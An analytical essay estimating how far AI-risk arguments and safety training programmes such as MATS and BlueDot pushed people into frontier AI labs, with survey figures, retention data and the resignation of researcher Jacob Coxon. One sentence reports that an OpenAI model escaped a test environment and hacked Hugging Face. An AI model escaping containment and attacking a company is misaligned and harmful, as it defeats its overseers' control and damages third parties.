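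The 217 people gave 867 answers in total. Roughly 45% to 50% clearly involved effective altruism or related communities. Other answers included a supportive family and an open mind.

The 2023 survey also asked for four influences without offering a list. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
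| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, a training programme for safety researchers | 6 | 2% |

Respondents credited Yudkowsky's essays about three times as often as Bostrom's work, although Bostrom made the academic case for taking AI risk seriously. They also credited Singer, a philosopher best known for his arguments about poverty and animals, slightly more often than Bostrom. A respondent might credit Singer with making them want to do good but have turned to AI only years later, for other reasons. Similarly, a university group could have given a student friends, an argument about AI, or both.

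Funded programmes also get much less than 60% of the credit, even though 60% of people named one, because everyone had four choices. A respondent who listed a partner, a teacher, natural curiosity and 80,000 Hours would count towards the 60% just as much as someone who thought 80,000 Hours was decisive.

The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2020 Open Philanthropy also gave people a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and asked how much each had helped. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the measures that used this list, but 13th or 15th on those that relied on people's own suggestions. In about a fifth of the 50 responses that staff examined closely, people contradicted themselves by naming one influence among the most important in their lives and then passing it over for another when they chose from the list.

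Open Philanthropy suspected that when asked whether an organisation had helped them, people sometimes answered according to whether they liked it. That is a good reason to prefer the unprompted answers, which people gave without seeing a list. But respondents still knew who was asking, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer. Those hoping for a grant may have been more likely to remember programmes it had funded.

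OpenAI did much better in the survey when the funder weighted respondents by how much good its advisers expected from their careers. OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. They may have been right that the job made them more useful, but they could already have worked in AI for years before taking it. The survey came shortly before the departures that led to Anthropic, so some of these people may have left soon afterwards.

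### What they would have done otherwise

One supporter whom Asya quotes had received a career grant and completed a fellowship in AI governance. They thought they would probably have entered the field anyway, but said the two programmes made them useful much faster. Both programmes could be among this person's top four influences even though, without them, the career might only have been delayed.

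The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) tried to allow for this when it reviewed its grants to local groups. It surveyed 145 members and judged that 86 of them (about 59%) had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. It then estimated how much the group had influenced each of the 86, rating the effect as weak for 64, moderate for 19 and strong for three. By that estimate, only 15% of the members surveyed had taken significant action with a moderate or strong push from their group. These figures are CEA's guesses about its own grants, and possibly few of the actions involved AI.

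In 2020, Open Philanthropy told survey respondents that, after choosing the main factors that influenced them, they would have to consider whether another event would have had a similar effect. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* includes no answers to this question among the survey's main findings. The answers would have been only partly useful, because an event can be replaceable even if the risk arguments are not. For example, if a student would have found Yudkowsky's essays without a university group, the group was replaceable, but the arguments might still have been essential. To estimate the share of career changes that the arguments caused, somebody would have to ask people what they would have done without any of them.

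People may also not know what moved them to change career. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its respondents might want to present themselves as ideal effective altruists who had always been sympathetic to the ideas. They might also misremember their younger selves as already believing what they believe now. This can distort answers in either direction. Someone who went into machine learning for the salary may recall a sense of purpose, and someone persuaded by a friend may be sure they would have made the move anyway.

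Even when people accurately remember what influenced them, cause and effect may be unclear. Open Philanthropy found that quite a few respondents had founded or run the university groups they credited. A student who starts an effective altruism group is already interested, so the group can hardly explain why she started it. Running it may still have increased her interest, as some respondents said.

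Rose calls the 2020 results primarily data about success stories, because people who tried this kind of work and gave up are mostly absent. This is a serious problem for estimating how often a programme succeeds, but it matters less for the causal share, which is a fraction of the people who did enter AI. The worst omission for the causal share is everyone who joined a lab for the money or because the work was interesting, since the advisers had little reason to recommend them.

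### How 60% can become 10%

The two percentages can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people at frontier labs came from other fields. Of these, 200 do risk-related work and know the funder's advisers, and all 200 take the survey. As in the real survey, 60% of respondents, or 120 people, name a programme that the funder supports.

Now suppose there had been no risk arguments or safety-branded labs. Of those 120 people, 80 would have gone into AI at about the same time anyway, because they were already learning to program neural networks or because their friends were. The other 40 would have stayed out. Of the 80 people who named no programme, 20 would also have stayed out, perhaps because it was a book that had persuaded them. In total, 60 of the 200 people, or 30%, would have stayed out.

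The funder did not survey the other 800, so its survey result is 60% regardless of what moved them. If 40 of them would have stayed out of AI, the causal share for the whole group is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If 240 of them got in only because a safety-branded lab was willing to train outsiders, the share is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

In the surveys, hundreds of people who work on AI risk described their lives in their own words, and they kept mentioning the same few groups and writers. It is hard to believe that all of them would have ended up in AI anyway, because nearly everyone would have to be wrong about what had influenced them. But most of the frontier workforce does not work on AI risk. Of the eight careers that Asya recounts at length, only one led to a job at a frontier lab, OpenAI. The others led mostly to grant-making, safety research outside the labs, and recruiting more people.

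### The wider movement

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which did not require an invitation from a funder, had roughly ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey that year. It asked what had most affected people's ability to do good, and the most common answers were personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. The importance of friends and of 80,000 Hours is therefore not just a result of whom the funder chose to survey, although the *EA Survey* covered people in every kind of career.

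The same series of surveys tracks which causes members think are most important. Among the 1,687 people who named at least one top priority in 2019, AI risk came third, behind global poverty and climate change, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that by 2022 AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health dominated the early surveys. Average support for work on AI risk has risen steadily since the surveys first covered it.

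This fits the accounts of people who moved from work on malaria nets to machine learning, but it doesn't show how many did. The average could have risen because members changed their minds, or because newcomers were already worried about AI. People can also think a cause deserves more resources without taking a job in it. For example, a doctor who rates AI risk above every other cause might donate to a safety nonprofit and keep practicing medicine.

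### Altman on Yudkowsky

Most of the people in the funder's surveys wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the companies that Yudkowsky most fears, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

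The compliment was presumably also a jab, given Yudkowsky's warnings. But Altman was there when OpenAI began, and the history of DeepMind's funding supports what he said about it. His "many" could mean a dozen founders and investors or several hundred engineers, and people can become interested in AGI without changing field. Altman's own path also had causes unrelated to the dangers of AI. Hagey attributes his enthusiasm for ambitious technology, including AI, partly to Peter Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stagnated.

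In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman described OpenAI's early recruiting pitch as "just come build AGI", without mentioning danger. He said the idea was so heretical that it put off 99% of people and left only talented, original thinkers. Fortune (2025) quotes him recalling that in 2014 people were afraid even to talk to him about it. Some of the people he recruited, such as Ilya Sutskever, were already AI researchers, so hiring them did not enlarge the field.

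Altman's two accounts are compatible because readers can accept one of Yudkowsky's claims without the other. He argues that machines far more capable than people are possible, perhaps soon, and that they would probably be a catastrophe. A physics student could have read him at 19, accepted the first claim, dismissed the second and joined OpenAI to help build AGI. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, she belongs in the causal share, but the funder's advisers would have had little reason to nominate her.

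## Where graduates of AI safety training programmes end up

Training programmes have better records than surveys of what people planned to do before they took up work on AI risk, because applicants describe their plans when they apply, while survey respondents have to remember them. Some programmes also trace what their graduates did afterwards. Programme staff want good results, but they publish enough detail for outsiders to check some of their claims.

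### How the programmes work

A newcomer usually takes an introductory course and then applies for a fellowship, in which the programme pays a stipend and an experienced researcher supervises a project for two or three months. A fellow who does well leaves with a paper and a reference to use in job applications.

The largest such fellowship is MATS, which began in late 2021 with about five people nominated from an online course. One of them was Ryan Kidd, who now co-directs it. He had studied for a physics doctorate in Queensland, where his interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI. By early 2026, 446 people had been through the programme. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for compute.

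About 2,200 people applied that summer and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. A language model screened out the weakest applications and helped score the others, and mentors then chose from the top 600 or so. For experimental research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' topics. A cosmologist who earned 90 out of 100 on everything would therefore drop to 72, while a machine-learning student with the same marks would stay at 90. Mathematical ability made up only 7% of the total. An outsider therefore had to be much better than an insider, or to have already done some AI research.

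Most fellows are not established scientists leaving another field. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that their median age is 27, a fifth are undergraduates, and about 15% have doctorates. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) described the typical participant as a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. He believed that most participants would have ended up in AI anyway.

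PIBBSS is more relevant to field switching, because it recruits researchers from other sciences, such as biology and the social sciences, and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. Fewer of its fellows than of MATS's were heading for machine learning, so a count of what they would otherwise have done would be more useful here than most of MATS's figures. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills that fellowships and labs expect. One MATS graduate, who learned more machine learning at ARENA afterwards, wished they had joined MATS a year later.

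Anthropic runs its own fellowship. According to *Coefficient Giving*, a partly machine-written page on Longterm Wiki, the fellowship pays $2,100 a week and more than 40% of fellows went on to full-time jobs. If that is right, the fellowship is partly a way to assess job candidates, and Anthropic might have filled many of the same posts without it.

Some people retrain on their own with a grant. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo, was doing a doctorate in machine learning when the Long-Term Future Fund paid him to start safety research in 2022. He said that after the grant "there was no excuse anymore". BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, also gives grants for career transitions. These grants probably matter more to people who would have to give up an established career. Good figures on what recipients do afterwards are scarce.

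### BlueDot's 123 alumni

BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment is the best-documented example of a programme trying to estimate its own effect. The course received 450 applications, accepted 342 people and cost £440 per student, according to *2022 AI alignment course*. Only 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when accepted.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 alumni were working roughly full-time on AI safety about two years after the course. BlueDot's staff counted them by searching for each participant online and sending out a survey. The 123 are 36% of the intake (BlueDot gives 37%) and 105 more than at the start of the course.

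BlueDot compared the jobs of these 105 graduates with the plans in their applications and found that 85 had already been interested in AI safety careers. The course may have helped them enter the field sooner. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost £440 a student, which works out to about £1,400 for each of the 105, or about £7,500 for each of the 20.

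Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the count, and might have drawn some of the 20 to AI safety anyway. But some of the 85 might have lost interest or failed to find a way in without the course. The 85 still matter for estimating the effect of the risk arguments, which had presumably persuaded many of them before they applied.

BlueDot Impact has since grown to more than 10,000 alumni, and it reports that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The older figures are still better evidence of cause and effect, because a graduate counted in that 25% may have been about to get the role anyway.

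### From 56 to one down to eight to one

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reported that only one respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

Two years later, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by the grant-maker Asya Bergal, gave a much less favourable ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs, 8:1, based on MATS's long-term career data. The commenter was probably Kidd, since they wrote of "our alumni". They did not give the number of people or define the categories.

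| Count of MATS alumni | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | 56 | 1 | 56:1 |
| Without independent researchers | 35 | 1 | 35:1 |
| First count plus two late replies in capabilities | 56 | 3 | 19:1 |
| 2026 comment | Not given | Not given | 8:1 |

Part of the gap comes from how few people the survey found working on capabilities. MATS knew of three alumni who described their work that way, but it left out two who answered after it had closed the data. It calculated that including them would raise the share to 4.1%, but argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. The three jobs are also hard to classify. MATS lists one person on Anthropic's pretraining team, one doing "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and one working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. But with so few cases, the survey could easily have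 missed a larger share. If 5% of alumni worked on capabilities, a random sample of 72 would include one or none about one time in eight.

The sample was not random, either. About 85 alumni did not reply, and someone who now trains large models has less reason to answer a survey from a safety programme. If 80% of all alumni worked on safety and 10% on capabilities, a ratio of 8:1, then about 15 of the 85 who did not reply would have been in capabilities, which is a high share but possible. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every graduate worked, mostly from public information, which would include people who ignore surveys.

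The later figure presumably also covers more recent graduates, and the earlier ones had had more time to change jobs. For all these reasons it is probably more accurate today. It also fits MATS's statement that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If 80% work in safety, a ratio of 8:1 means that 10% work in capabilities. Ten percent of all 446 fellows would be about 45 people, less than 1% of the number Anthropic alone employed in September 2026.

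### What job titles leave out

Neither ratio measures how many graduates joined the frontier workforce. When a reader asked whether "alignment/control" included safety jobs at the labs, MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen that category. A programme could therefore send half its graduates to safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic and still report almost no capabilities researchers.

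Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at Jane Street. After a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships, including one at DeepMind, he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, and he is now at Google DeepMind. In his own account for Bergal's essay, he also credits an effective altruism group at Cambridge and a summer programme he attended as a teenager. He counts as a safety researcher throughout, but that label does not show that these two frontier labs might never have employed him if he had not come across the arguments about AI risk.

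Safety work can also make AI more useful, as RLHF did. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he was undecided whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily, and thought somebody else would soon have developed it anyway.

A programme's effect also depends on what its graduates would otherwise have done. MATS asked its fellows in the winter of 2023–24 what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer. 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Many were therefore already on their way into safety work. In the 2024 survey, one graduate thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

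Programmes can also change who gets a job without changing how many jobs there are. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A better CV may just put one qualified applicant ahead of another. But Kidd says that hiring managers in AI safety have money and vacancies and can't find enough people who meet their standards. If so, a trusted reference could help fill a post that would otherwise stay empty.

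### The ratio argument

In the comments on Bergal's essay, one reader worried that capacity-building supplies people to capabilities teams and so brings dangerous AI closer. Another replied that it could still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the graduates would go into capabilities.

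The argument works well if safety depends on finishing enough research in time. If dangerous AI is 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work away, then without the extra people, 10,000 capabilities researchers would reach it in ten years, while 1,000 safety researchers would complete 10,000 researcher-years of work. With the extra people, dangerous AI would arrive almost six months sooner, but the safety researchers would complete nearly 14,300 researcher-years of work before it did.

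But some preparations take time no matter how many people work on them. Governments need years to negotiate treaties and pass laws, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. For this kind of work, 500 extra safety researchers don't make up for losing six months.

The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers can also improve when a programme mostly trains people to build more powerful AI. If the ratio starts at 10:1, any programme that adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher improves it. A programme that sent 900 graduates into capabilities and 100 into safety would improve it slightly, to 9.9:1.

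Above all, the ratio does not show whether a programme sped up AI, because that depends on what the graduates would have done without it. If all 1,000 graduates would have stayed out of AI, the programme increased the number of capabilities researchers by 5%. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, this would speed up a field with a fixed amount of compute by about 2.7%. But if all 1,000 would have gone into capabilities, the programme reduced the number of capabilities researchers from 11,000 to 10,500. The ratio is 7:1 in both cases. Kidd believes most MATS fellows would have ended up in AI anyway, which makes the second case more relevant to MATS.

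In 2023 Kidd guessed that an additional typical MATS graduate working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because most of the latter worked on things like image generation. The writer of the 2026 comment that gave the 8:1 figure suggested that one new safety researcher may offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, but also thought ten was reasonable. By either estimate MATS does far more good than harm. But nobody has measured how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets, and the people who run MATS have an obvious reason to favour a high number.

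Another commenter questioned whether all safety research should count as a benefit. Some of it makes current models reliable enough to sell but may not work on much more capable ones. If so, it could speed up AI development without doing much to make the eventual systems safe.

### Whether capacity-building produced the labs

In arguing for capacity-building, Bergal says that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field can nearly double their lifetime impact. Her team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She thinks that many recent hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting programmes or joining them early. 80,000 Hours argues in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the field would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment.

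The most serious criticism in the discussion came from a commenter who suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but thought that if they did, capacity-building had probably done much more harm than good so far.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames capacity-building for the labs must also credit it with equally indirect benefits. People who worried about AI early now have a public record of having done so for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them for help working out what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

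Bergal, who evidently wrote the next reply, largely agreed. She doubted that the labs had sped up AI by enough for society to have made good use of the time lost. She thought that without the movement, people would have faced the same dangers and understood them less. She also expected capacity-building to speed up AI much less in future, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons.

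Her last point is strong, at least for ordinary graduates. Her answer about the past is weaker, because it compares the actual world with one that lacks both the labs and the movement. A critic could wish for a world with the writing and the safety research but without the introductions to investors. The charge has little to do with courses and fellowships. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through a conference 11 years before MATS existed, and Anthropic's founders were already working in AI.

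Counting graduates ignores how much influence each one has. If one of MATS's 446 fellows founded a successful frontier lab, that person could speed up AI more than all the others in capabilities jobs combined, but the ratio would hardly change. Founding organisations is common among alumni. MATS says about 10% of them have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

As a rough test of whether a programme is good, Habryka asks whether it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. The test is useful because these incentives keep influencing graduates after they take their first job. Habryka is not a neutral judge, since the test would count against Anthropic's own fellowship and in favour of much of what Lightcone does. MATS would get a mixed result because its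 graduates go to both labs and independent organisations.

One commenter in the discussion guessed that half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems. Another objected that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. A different reader asked whether powerful AI might be too close for capacity-building to be the priority. Someone, probably Bergal, replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, so most programmes still make sense. If the guess about newcomers is right, new graduates will add less to both safety and capabilities, and earlier cohorts will account for most of the programmes' effect. Donors are still expanding the programmes. Kairos, which supports university groups and a mentoring scheme, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to EA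 Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*.

### Listing jobs at the labs

The same dispute arose over the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic and described OpenAI as a company "with roles working on AI alignment & safety". *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that 80,000 Hours should know about the safety researchers who had left OpenAI and about the race between the labs, even if newcomers can't be expected to.

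The post argues against even safety jobs at the labs, on the grounds that safety techniques help companies turn models into products, research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and competition changes what a lab does with its safety staff. These are real drawbacks, but if they generally outweighed the benefits, labs would do less harm by spending less on safety. That is hard to believe without much stronger evidence. Critics also complained about listings with no obvious connection to safety, such as IT support at OpenAI.

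The organisation usually advises people to consider safety jobs at the labs but avoid work that mainly speeds up capabilities. This addresses part of the complaint, because it is a reason to list an alignment job at OpenAI, though not an IT support job there.

A job listing is likely to enlarge a lab's staff only if the lab is struggling to fill the role. Otherwise it mostly helps a candidate who worries about AI take the place of someone less worried.

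## What became of people who joined for safety reasons

A person who joins a frontier lab adds to its workforce only while they stay. Suppose 100 more people a year join the labs because of arguments about AI risk, after allowing for pass-through. If they stay nine years on average, the workforce will eventually be 900 people larger than it would have been, compared with 300 if they stay three years.

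### Staying, drifting and leaving

Many people who joined to work on safety still do. Neel Nanda moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind but still works on interpretability. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Benton, whom he managed there, Hubinger has worked on AI risk for almost a decade. Samuel Marks, who has a doctorate in mathematics, leads another safety team at the company.

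Those who stayed are still worried. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Only a handful of people have resigned publicly, so evidently far more people worry than leave.

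Tom Brown, who joined OpenAI to help with safety, was later first author on the GPT-3 paper. He could do capabilities work without changing his mind about safety, because Dario Amodei's safety team wanted larger models for its own research.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have moved from safety to capabilities work. MATS's figures show what kind of work its graduates do, but not how many started in safety and then moved. Even a low rate of movement would matter. In the earlier example, the risk arguments added 200 people to safety work and a net 40 to capabilities work. If 5% of the safety staff moved to capabilities each year, about 45 of the 200 would have moved after five years, and the net addition to capabilities would roughly double unless others moved from capabilities to safety.

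Moving to a lab with a weaker safety appeal makes much less difference to the size of the frontier workforce than founding a company can. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, had not joined Anthropic for safety reasons anyway. OpenAI could replace Amodei and the six colleagues who left with him, but the company they founded, Anthropic, had thousands of staff within six years. Many of those staff would otherwise be at rival labs, but it is hard to believe that all of them would.

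Other people leave the frontier labs but keep working on AI risk. Joe Benton, who competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. His essay explains why he left Anthropic, but not why he joined it. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but he doubts that governments will act while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

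### How long people stay

SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people kept leaving at the same rate, the average stay would be about nine years at Anthropic and five at OpenAI.

Those averages are long extrapolations from young companies. Most of Anthropic's staff joined after the end of 2024, so nobody knows yet how long they will stay. The figures also don't separate people who changed field or joined for safety reasons from everyone else. Field switchers might leave sooner, since some are on leave from a university and can go back, or they might stay longer if the mission matters more to them than to their colleagues.

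High retention is weak evidence of commitment to safety. Google DeepMind's retention was almost as high as Anthropic's, although its safety appeal was much weaker, and employees of a company whose shares are rising fast have a financial reason to stay.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, which is capabilities work, whereas most of the well-known researchers who had left labs with a public warning had worked on safety.

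Coxon had known the arguments about AI risk for years, having read *Superintelligence* at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal profile. He won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Benton was a teammate, and then studied mathematics at Cambridge. OpenAI released GPT-3 as he was graduating in 2020, which he called "the 'wow' moment". He then lived among London's rationalists, a community that prizes careful reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism, and tried commodity trading, applying statistical models to energy prices. An acquaintance remembered him constantly weighing up careers.

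In 2023 Coxon joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field. He worked on projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo. He doesn't seem to have said he joined to make AI safer, and his comment about GPT-3 suggests he was impressed by what AI could do.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher hostile to effective altruism, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a committed "doomer" who took lab jobs to change the labs from inside. He points to Coxon's time at Newspeak House, a London centre for political technology, and to a reported $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Coefficient Giving. He concedes that the exact sum is online gossip, and even if the scholarship is real, it shows only that Coxon moved in these circles. Goertzel also cites 80,000 Hours' advice to work at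 the labs, but the organisation usually advises against jobs like pretraining.

Coxon might well have entered AI anyway. Three of his Olympiad teammates also went to work at AI labs, so someone with his talents and friends had several routes into the field. If OpenAI's residency had a fixed number of places, he took one that would have gone to another newcomer, so at least at first his joining did not enlarge the workforce.

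Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026 partly because it was known for its safety efforts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried. Anthropic gained an experienced pretraining researcher, but the frontier workforce did not grow, because he already belonged to it.

Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. But in July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a METR report in late August made the episode look worse. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses and briefly considered moving into safety work, but decided against it because even that "felt like being complicit in the race".

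*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, gives a former Anthropic employee's two reasons for resigning: AI was speeding up, and it was not under control. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI.

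Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. While at OpenAI, he noticed safety researchers leaving but was not alarmed, because he assumed that governments would coordinate if they had to. He told Booth that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that everything might go wrong. He resigned about a decade after reading Bostrom, having spent the last three of those years helping to build the systems he now fears. As with Catherine Olsson, his later concerns are poor evidence of why he entered the field.

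### Bengio's appeal and the reply to it

A month later Bengio quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race and concentrated on their work. He admitted that he had once done something similar. He wanted to keep doing work he loved, so for years he told himself that the risks were remote and that other people would find fixes in time.

Bengio argues for leaving the companies. He says safety work inside them is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such a system morally. He also doubts that regulation will arrive in time. His alternative is LawZero, to which the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

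The usual reply, which Benton had heard from safety researchers, is that less conscientious people would take their places. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning similarly in his resignation thread, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He wrote that the company believes it has to build the technology itself, despite the risk, because nobody else will act responsibly.

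This reply is stronger for safety researchers than for people who train models. A safety researcher who cares less may miss a dangerous flaw or keep quiet about it, so her predecessor's departure could make the lab less safe without slowing it down. But a pretraining researcher with fewer scruples than Coxon will probably do much the same work he did. Staying in such a job helps only if a worried researcher uses it to influence decisions, and Coxon had tried talking to his bosses. The reply also leaves out what people do after they leave. A safety researcher who moves to LawZero or METR may do more good there, even if her successor at the lab does less.

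### Joining and leaving compared

Whether a lab would replace people who leave is much the same question as whether it would have filled their jobs if they had never joined. If the pass-through is 0.5, 100 people who join the labs raise total employment by 50, and 100 similar people who leave lower it by 50. If it is 0.13, both figures are 13. Someone who stays because the lab would simply replace them should therefore accept that the lab would probably have filled the job without them in the first place. Likewise, a critic who thinks that worried recruits sped up AI a great deal should expect it to slow down if they leave.

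A researcher's departure can remove more from the workforce than their arrival added, because they gain experience in between. Suppose OpenAI's second choice in 2023 would have been 90% as productive as Coxon, so that hiring him added only a tenth of a researcher. By 2026 he had three years' experience of training frontier models. If a replacement without that experience were only 60% as productive in the first year, his leaving would remove four-tenths of a researcher for that year. His joining would still have added only a tenth, because the second choice would also have had three years' experience by then. A lab can instead hire an experienced researcher from a rival, but the rival then has a gap to fill. Coxon's departure probably left a smaller gap at Anthropic than this example suggests, because he had been there for only four months.

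However, the labs are so large that losing some researchers might slow them only slightly. Under the formula Tadepalli used for research progress, a lab of 2,000 researchers that lost 100 would slow down by about 2.8% if it replaced none of them, and by 1.4% if it replaced half with equally good people. AI agents could also take over some of the work, which they couldn't have done when the early field switchers joined.

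These estimates treat each person as average and assume replacements are available. Few people have trained a frontier model, so a lab that could replace one of them within weeks might struggle to replace 50 who left together. Bengio's appeal would therefore slow the labs more per person if many people acted on it at once.

Apart from any effect on staffing, leaving can also affect AI development by drawing public attention. Hardly anyone noticed when Coxon joined OpenAI, but his resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. If the attention leads to regulation or an agreement between labs, Coxon may slow AI far more by leaving than he sped it up by joining. His share of the credit would be hard to judge, though. Leaders of rival labs called for a slowdown within days of his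 resignation, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own call two days before the resignation.

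## Employment and publication records on scientists who change field

Few researchers explain a job change in public as Jacob Coxon did, but almost all of them appear in payroll records, and many publish papers. In 2026 two teams of economists used such records to follow tens of thousands of researchers in AI and computer science. Their studies are good evidence of where these researchers work and what they earn, but contain much less about people who came from physics and nothing about why anyone entered the field.

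### 42,000 AI researchers

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, 2026) linked a database of academic papers to US Census Bureau records that cover more than 95% of the country's private-sector jobs. They matched 63% of the author entries on papers to workers by name, location and employer. They could then follow each matched person's employer and earnings from 2001 to 2021, even if that person stopped publishing.

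In 2001, 48% of these AI researchers worked in industry. By 2019, 68% did. "Industry" here means everything outside universities and business schools, including hospitals, so it is far broader than the frontier labs. Universities did not empty, either, because the whole field was growing:

| | AI researchers in universities | In industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | 3,800 | 3,500 | 6,800 |
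| Around 2010 | 8,200 | 12,000 | 19,000 |
| Around 2020 | 12,000 | 22,500 | 34,000 |

(Someone who moved during a period counts in both middle columns.) The total nearly tripled in the first decade, mostly before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and before OpenAI existed. AI was evidently attracting many people when hardly any of them had read about its dangers.

Pay also rose. At the 99th percentile, an AI researcher in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. At the same percentile in universities, pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $300,000 to about $1.5 million, not counting unexercised stock options.

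The $1.5 million figure comes from comparing the best-paid people in each sector, so it doesn't measure what a given professor would gain by leaving. To estimate that, Akcigit and his co-authors compared AI researchers who left for industry with similar ones who moved between universities. Three years later, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 63% more. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%.

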